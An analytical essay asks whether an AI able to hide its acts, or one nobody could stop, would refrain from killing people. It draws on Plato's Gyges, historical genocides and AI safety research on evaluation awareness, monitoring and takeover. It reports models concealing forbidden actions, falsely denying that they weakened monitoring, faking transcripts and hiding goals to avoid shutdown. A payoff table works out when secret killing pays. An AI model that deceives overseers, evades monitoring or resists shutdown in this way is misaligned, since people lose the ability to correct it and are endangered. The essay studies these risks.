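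At least one AI model has reportedly concealed what it did. Højmark and colleagues cite a Claude Mythos system card, a document that a developer publishes about a new model. It describes a model that obtained answers it was not allowed to see, then disguised this, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like the governments that killed in secret, the model expected a reaction and went ahead anyway. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring, but the company had no satisfying explanation and acknowledged that the agents involved might only have been too persistent in their tasks.

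A model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake, or use approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The second motive resembles that of an official who behaves well because he fears prosecution. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model would have no reason to keep satisfying graders who could no longer affect that goal. The first kind of model might be no safer without a grader, because it would have no approval to guide it. Both kinds look the same in their experiment while someone is grading, so the results give little indication of what an AI would do if nobody could punish or stop it.

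### Would present methods detect a problem?

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a rough idea of how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 per cent more comments about being tested than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

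A model can also respond to a grader without mentioning one. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Better scores are therefore ambiguous. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests since 2025. Its newer models may be less inclined to blackmail people, or they may recognise a scenario that the press has described many times. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on tests, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control.

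The independent evaluator METR reached a similar judgement in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

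METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training, so its reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. The experiments may also become less informative, because more capable models should be better at spotting tests. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the newer model GPT-5.5 treated a choice between the user's and the grader's preferences as a test and sided with the user. The testers hoped for that behaviour, but the model chose it because it saw the choice as a test, so the example doesn't show what it would have done for a user outside one.

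## Would an AI that could hide its acts have reason to hold back?

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. Gyges gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would steal and kill as freely as an unjust one, because people are just only when they cannot safely be unjust.

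Morris and Singpurwalla (2013), in *Ring of Gyges*, say this challenge rests on three claims: that justice is an agreement among people too weak to get away with doing wrong, that happiness lies in possessions and power, and that people have reason to do only what makes them happy. Plato's Socrates rejects the first two. He describes justice as a healthy order of the soul, so Gyges ruins himself even if nobody catches him. The philosopher David Gauthier accepts that justice is an agreement but replies that people need companionship and cooperation, which a magic ring can't supply. Followers of Kant reject the third claim and hold that all rational beings owe one another just treatment, whether or not they gain from it.

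These replies were written for human beings. An AI's goals could be perfectly ordered and include nothing about people, and a powerful enough AI might not need anyone's cooperation. If the Kantians are right, an AI would have a reason to be just, but it might understand that reason without being motivated by it.

### What an audience does to a killer

Audiences have influenced human killers by threatening punishment, by withholding esteem, and by making them see their acts through other people's eyes, which can trouble their conscience. Horthy stopped the deportation trains when the Allies could bomb his capital and put him on trial. Himmler wanted his officers to think of themselves as decent men. Evidence of conscience is harder to find, though some officials may have used euphemisms to avoid feeling guilty.

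Of the reasons to hold back, punishment applies most easily to an AI. Developers can shut a system down, retrain it or limit its access. Even a system that feels no fear has reason to avoid being shut down, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once it is off. But the threat works only while someone can carry it out.

The desire for esteem is a less certain reason for an AI to hold back. People want esteem partly for its own sake, and training might lead an AI to seek approval that way too. But an AI that took control of its grader could give itself the top score.

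An audience can appeal to an agent's conscience only if the agent already has values. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that people behave more carefully when they know someone is watching, whereas a model that has been told nothing about an observer may have no belief about one at all. That contrast is probably too strong as a general rule, because some models bring up graders that nobody has mentioned. But a model can predict what a grader will reward without agreeing with the grader.

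### An AI that humans can still stop

In the decision model used earlier, a government hides a killing only if its loss from exposure, A, lies between a floor and a ceiling. For an AI that humans can still shut down, A is very high, because exposure could prevent everything it might achieve later. Hiding may also take little effort for software that can alter its own records. Suppose the killing is worth 10 to the AI and hiding it reduces that value by 1.

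| Situation | Cost of exposure (A) | Chance of exposure (p) | Open killing | Hidden killing | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans can stop the AI and watch it closely | 90 | 0.2 | −80 | −9 | Refrain |
| Humans can stop the AI but rarely see what it does | 90 | 0.02 | −80 | 7.2 | Hide |
| Nobody can stop the AI | 0 | 0.02 | 10 | 9 | Kill openly |

With these numbers, fear of exposure restrains an AI that can be stopped as long as the chance of exposure stays above 10 per cent. Below that, the AI does better to kill in secret. If the AI hides its acts well enough to push the chance below 10 per cent, good monitoring can restore the deterrent by raising it again.

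An AI that expects someone to check its acts may also try to beat the check. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents, during a cybersecurity test, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed interest in tampering with the transcripts, and some managed to fake records of what they had done. The check they expected had apparently never been built. Believing in it was enough to encourage concealment but did not stop the attack.

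A patient AI could also wait to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that wanted to preserve itself would hide its goals while it was weaker than humans, and that any deal with it would probably last only until it could take over. Years of good behaviour from such an AI would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

### An AI that nobody can stop

A dominant AI, one that no human or rival system could punish or stop, would have almost nothing to lose if its acts were exposed, so hiding them would be wasted effort. Gyges needed his ring of invisibility to become king, but had much less use for it after that. Talat, too, became frank with the American ambassador once he had little to fear from the United States.

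It would therefore not be reassuring if a dominant AI concealed nothing, since it might have done nothing worth hiding or might simply have no reason to fear anyone's reaction. Signs of concealment would even be mildly encouraging, because they would suggest that someone could still punish it.

If the AI would face no penalty, whether it has reason to hold back depends on what it would gain from killing. According to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), a sane being has no obvious reason to kill others unless they are a real threat to it, and keeping people well would probably take very little of a superintelligence's resources. But people could be a threat, because they could build another superintelligence. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing them would be easier than watching all of them closely enough to prevent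 this.

People might also die without the AI having any interest in their deaths. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

David Hume described a similar case in the eighteenth century. According to Morris and Singpurwalla, he wrote that if people lived among rational creatures too weak ever to resist them, they would owe those creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but nothing as a matter of justice. He thought people were already in this position towards animals. Human treatment of farm animals suggests that a duty of gentle usage can offer little protection when fulfilling it is expensive.

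### Values learned in training

An AI might still hold back because it has learned values that do not depend on being seen. Many people would return a wallet they found in an empty street, and developers try to train models to be honest and harmless in every situation.

Baum and colleagues reply that training through rewards cannot favour this kind of integrity. Their example is an email agent that must keep private messages confidential but could rescue a stalled deal by forwarding one. One version of the agent never forwards private messages, and the other forwards them only when nobody would notice. If the grader would catch a leak, both versions behave well and earn the same reward. If the grader would miss it, the second version closes the deal and earns more. Outside training, nobody scores either version. So training never favours the first version and sometimes favours the second,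 especially when it gives large rewards for finished tasks.

They add that rewards can teach an AI only that breaking a rule carries a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh even when detection is certain. A dominant AI could face far larger gains than any in its training. Tests cannot show how a model behaves unobserved, because recording its behavior is a way of observing it. They propose making forbidden actions impossible for the agent, which would work only while humans controlled what it could do.

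The argument seems to apply to children too, since parents can punish only the lies they detect, yet many children grow up honest. Children probably start with a capacity for sympathy and shame that a model may lack, but the example shows that rewards alone don't determine what a learner becomes. Baum and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept that "always comply" may be easier to learn than a rule with a hidden exception, and they do not claim that every trained model has the exception.

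In the coding tasks of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet followed a rule without being told to, while five other models broke it to raise their scores. A third of the agents that cheated considered whether they would be caught. The difference between models suggests that some training works better than other training, but the experimenters recorded every action, so the result can't show what Claude would do if nobody could find out.

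Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even sincere values would be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not 95 per cent nice. It might preserve people but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as people might rid nature of its cruellest parasites. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Several of their examples leave people alive in bad conditions, so the argument is stronger against hopes of a good future than against hopes of survival, though they consider survival unlikely too.

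### Rivals and successors

Competition from other AI systems might give an AI a selfish reason to spare people. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that cares nothing for human welfare but wants something humans produce, such as zinc. If people can move their production to a rival AI, the first AI takes less so that they will stay.

Thompson finds that even an AI without rivals may prefer to tax people. Suppose it gets T in every period if it taxes them. If it seizes everything instead, it gets S at once and only s in each later period, because people stop producing much. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Taxing is at least as good if

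δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, an AI taxes if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be that patient.

This works only while people are worth keeping. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". If the AI could replace people with machines that yielded 7 per period, s would be 7, and δ would have to be at least 1.33, which is impossible. Thompson answers that the AI's own computing power would have better uses than making zinc, so it could leave such work to humans. But people also use land and energy, and if machines could use them more productively, the AI would lose output by leaving them to people.

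Other AIs, including ones built later, might also see an AI that had killed its makers as a dangerous partner. The human record gives this only modest support, since Turkey's allies avoided the word "genocide". Other AIs might also want humans out of the way, or might reasonably infer only that the killer was ruthless towards the weak. A dominant AI has no rival to fear at present, so this argument applies only if it expects to meet an equal later.

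### Simulators and distant civilisations

A dominant AI might not be able to rule out that it was being tested. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity ever builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, humanity should run many simulations of worlds like ours in which an AI takes over. The simulators would give ten real planets to any AI that spared its humans and committed never to harm them. An AI that harmed them would get at most a server to run on. The AI would have to make this commitment before it became clever enough to tell whether its world was real.

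An AI that only wanted as many planets as possible would lose one planet by sparing people if the world was real and gain ten if it was such a simulation. It would expect a net gain from sparing them if it put the chance of being in one above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

Matolcsi quotes several objections from Soares, including that humanity may succeed in so few possible versions of history that the survivors would not have enough planets to give in exchange for saving all the others, and that they might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that the odds should be counted from 200 years ago, when more outcomes were still open, and that a few willing people could provide everything needed. The second reply is persuasive, but the first depends on odds that nobody knows. The AI would also have to guess what its simulators wanted, and if it thought its world was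 simulated, it might conclude that the people in it were not real. Matolcsi also warns that the takeover could be deadly even if the AI spared people afterwards.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a larger audience, a "cosmic host" made up of whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos as a whole, such as simulators, very advanced civilisations or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms. It could influence even an AI it could not reach, by predicting how the AI would behave and rewarding or penalising it in places the AI cared about. Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow the host's norms if doing so serves their interests. If the only reasons to follow them are moral, perhaps only an AI with moral motives would do so.

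It is unclear whether cosmic norms would protect humans. Bostrom allows that if most of the host's members were AIs that had escaped their makers' control and shared a goal, they might welcome another such AI. They might even reward it for the takeover, as comrades rewarded some fighters in El Fasher. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* suggests sending other civilisations a message asking them to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea of a cosmic host rests on poorly grounded assumptions about how aliens and superintelligences think, and asks whether it is mostly unfalsifiable.

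Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would not respect other civilisations. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* includes a parable by Soares in which an AI burns every human for fuel, destroys young alien civilisations and fills galaxies with puppet shows that have "no audience". The parable is a reply to the hope that an AI would be kind to weaker aliens, but Bostrom's host could be older and stronger than the AI.

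People believed in an unseen judge long before computers existed. Many of the killers in Rwanda believed in a God who saw everything, and some of them killed people in churches.

### How many people might die

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives rough estimates of how many people would die if AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions took over. Its author would expect about half of all people to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

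His estimate depends on how little an AI would give up by sparing people. Keeping them alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually obtain by well under a billionth. A very slight preference for sparing them, or a little compensation from aliens or simulators, could therefore be enough. Such motives would not protect people much during the takeover itself, when killing them might improve the AI's chances of winning. Sparing people could also become a greater sacrifice if several AIs were racing to expand and none could risk falling behind.

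In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies that people don't give things away merely because they can afford to. An AI that used all the rest of the Sun's light would give up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the total by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and he would not send it to a stranger who asked. The comparison shows that even a tiny sacrifice requires a motive, but not that an AI would lack one, and many rich people do give money to strangers.

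The disagreement is mainly about whether such an AI would have a slight motive to hold back, and there is hardly any evidence on that. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for lacking the evidence its title leads readers to expect. A Lawfare review calls the book's thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard it is to align an AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The same uncertainty applies to more hopeful estimates.

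### Where the comparison with human killers fails

Every government in the historical cases needed many helpers, and those helpers were also an audience. Some refused, like the governor of Yozgat, or talked later, like the Syrian mechanic. An AI could instead use copies of itself, and robots for physical work, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes. *Liberty by Design* warns that automation would remove the same check on human rulers.

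The check might not disappear completely. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies while it still needed them. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans's argument that an AI might not try to seize everything, because it could not be sure of controlling the other AIs it would have to use. But copies of an AI might not restrain one another. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

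Human killers also share an evolved concern for reputation. Himmler wanted to seem decent even when he imagined a future in which Germany had won and nobody could punish him. Gauthier's answer to Glaucon relies on humans being "neither all-powerful nor all-sufficient", and a dominant AI might be close to both. It might have picked up something like a concern for reputation from human writing, but nobody knows whether that concern would last once the AI no longer needed anyone's approval.

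The comparison can also make an AI look worse than it would be. An AI that was indifferent to people would have no hatred like the Nazi leaders' to overcome, so a much weaker reason might be enough to make it spare people. It would share Himmler's fear of later revenge only if it thought the survivors could one day build something able to threaten it.
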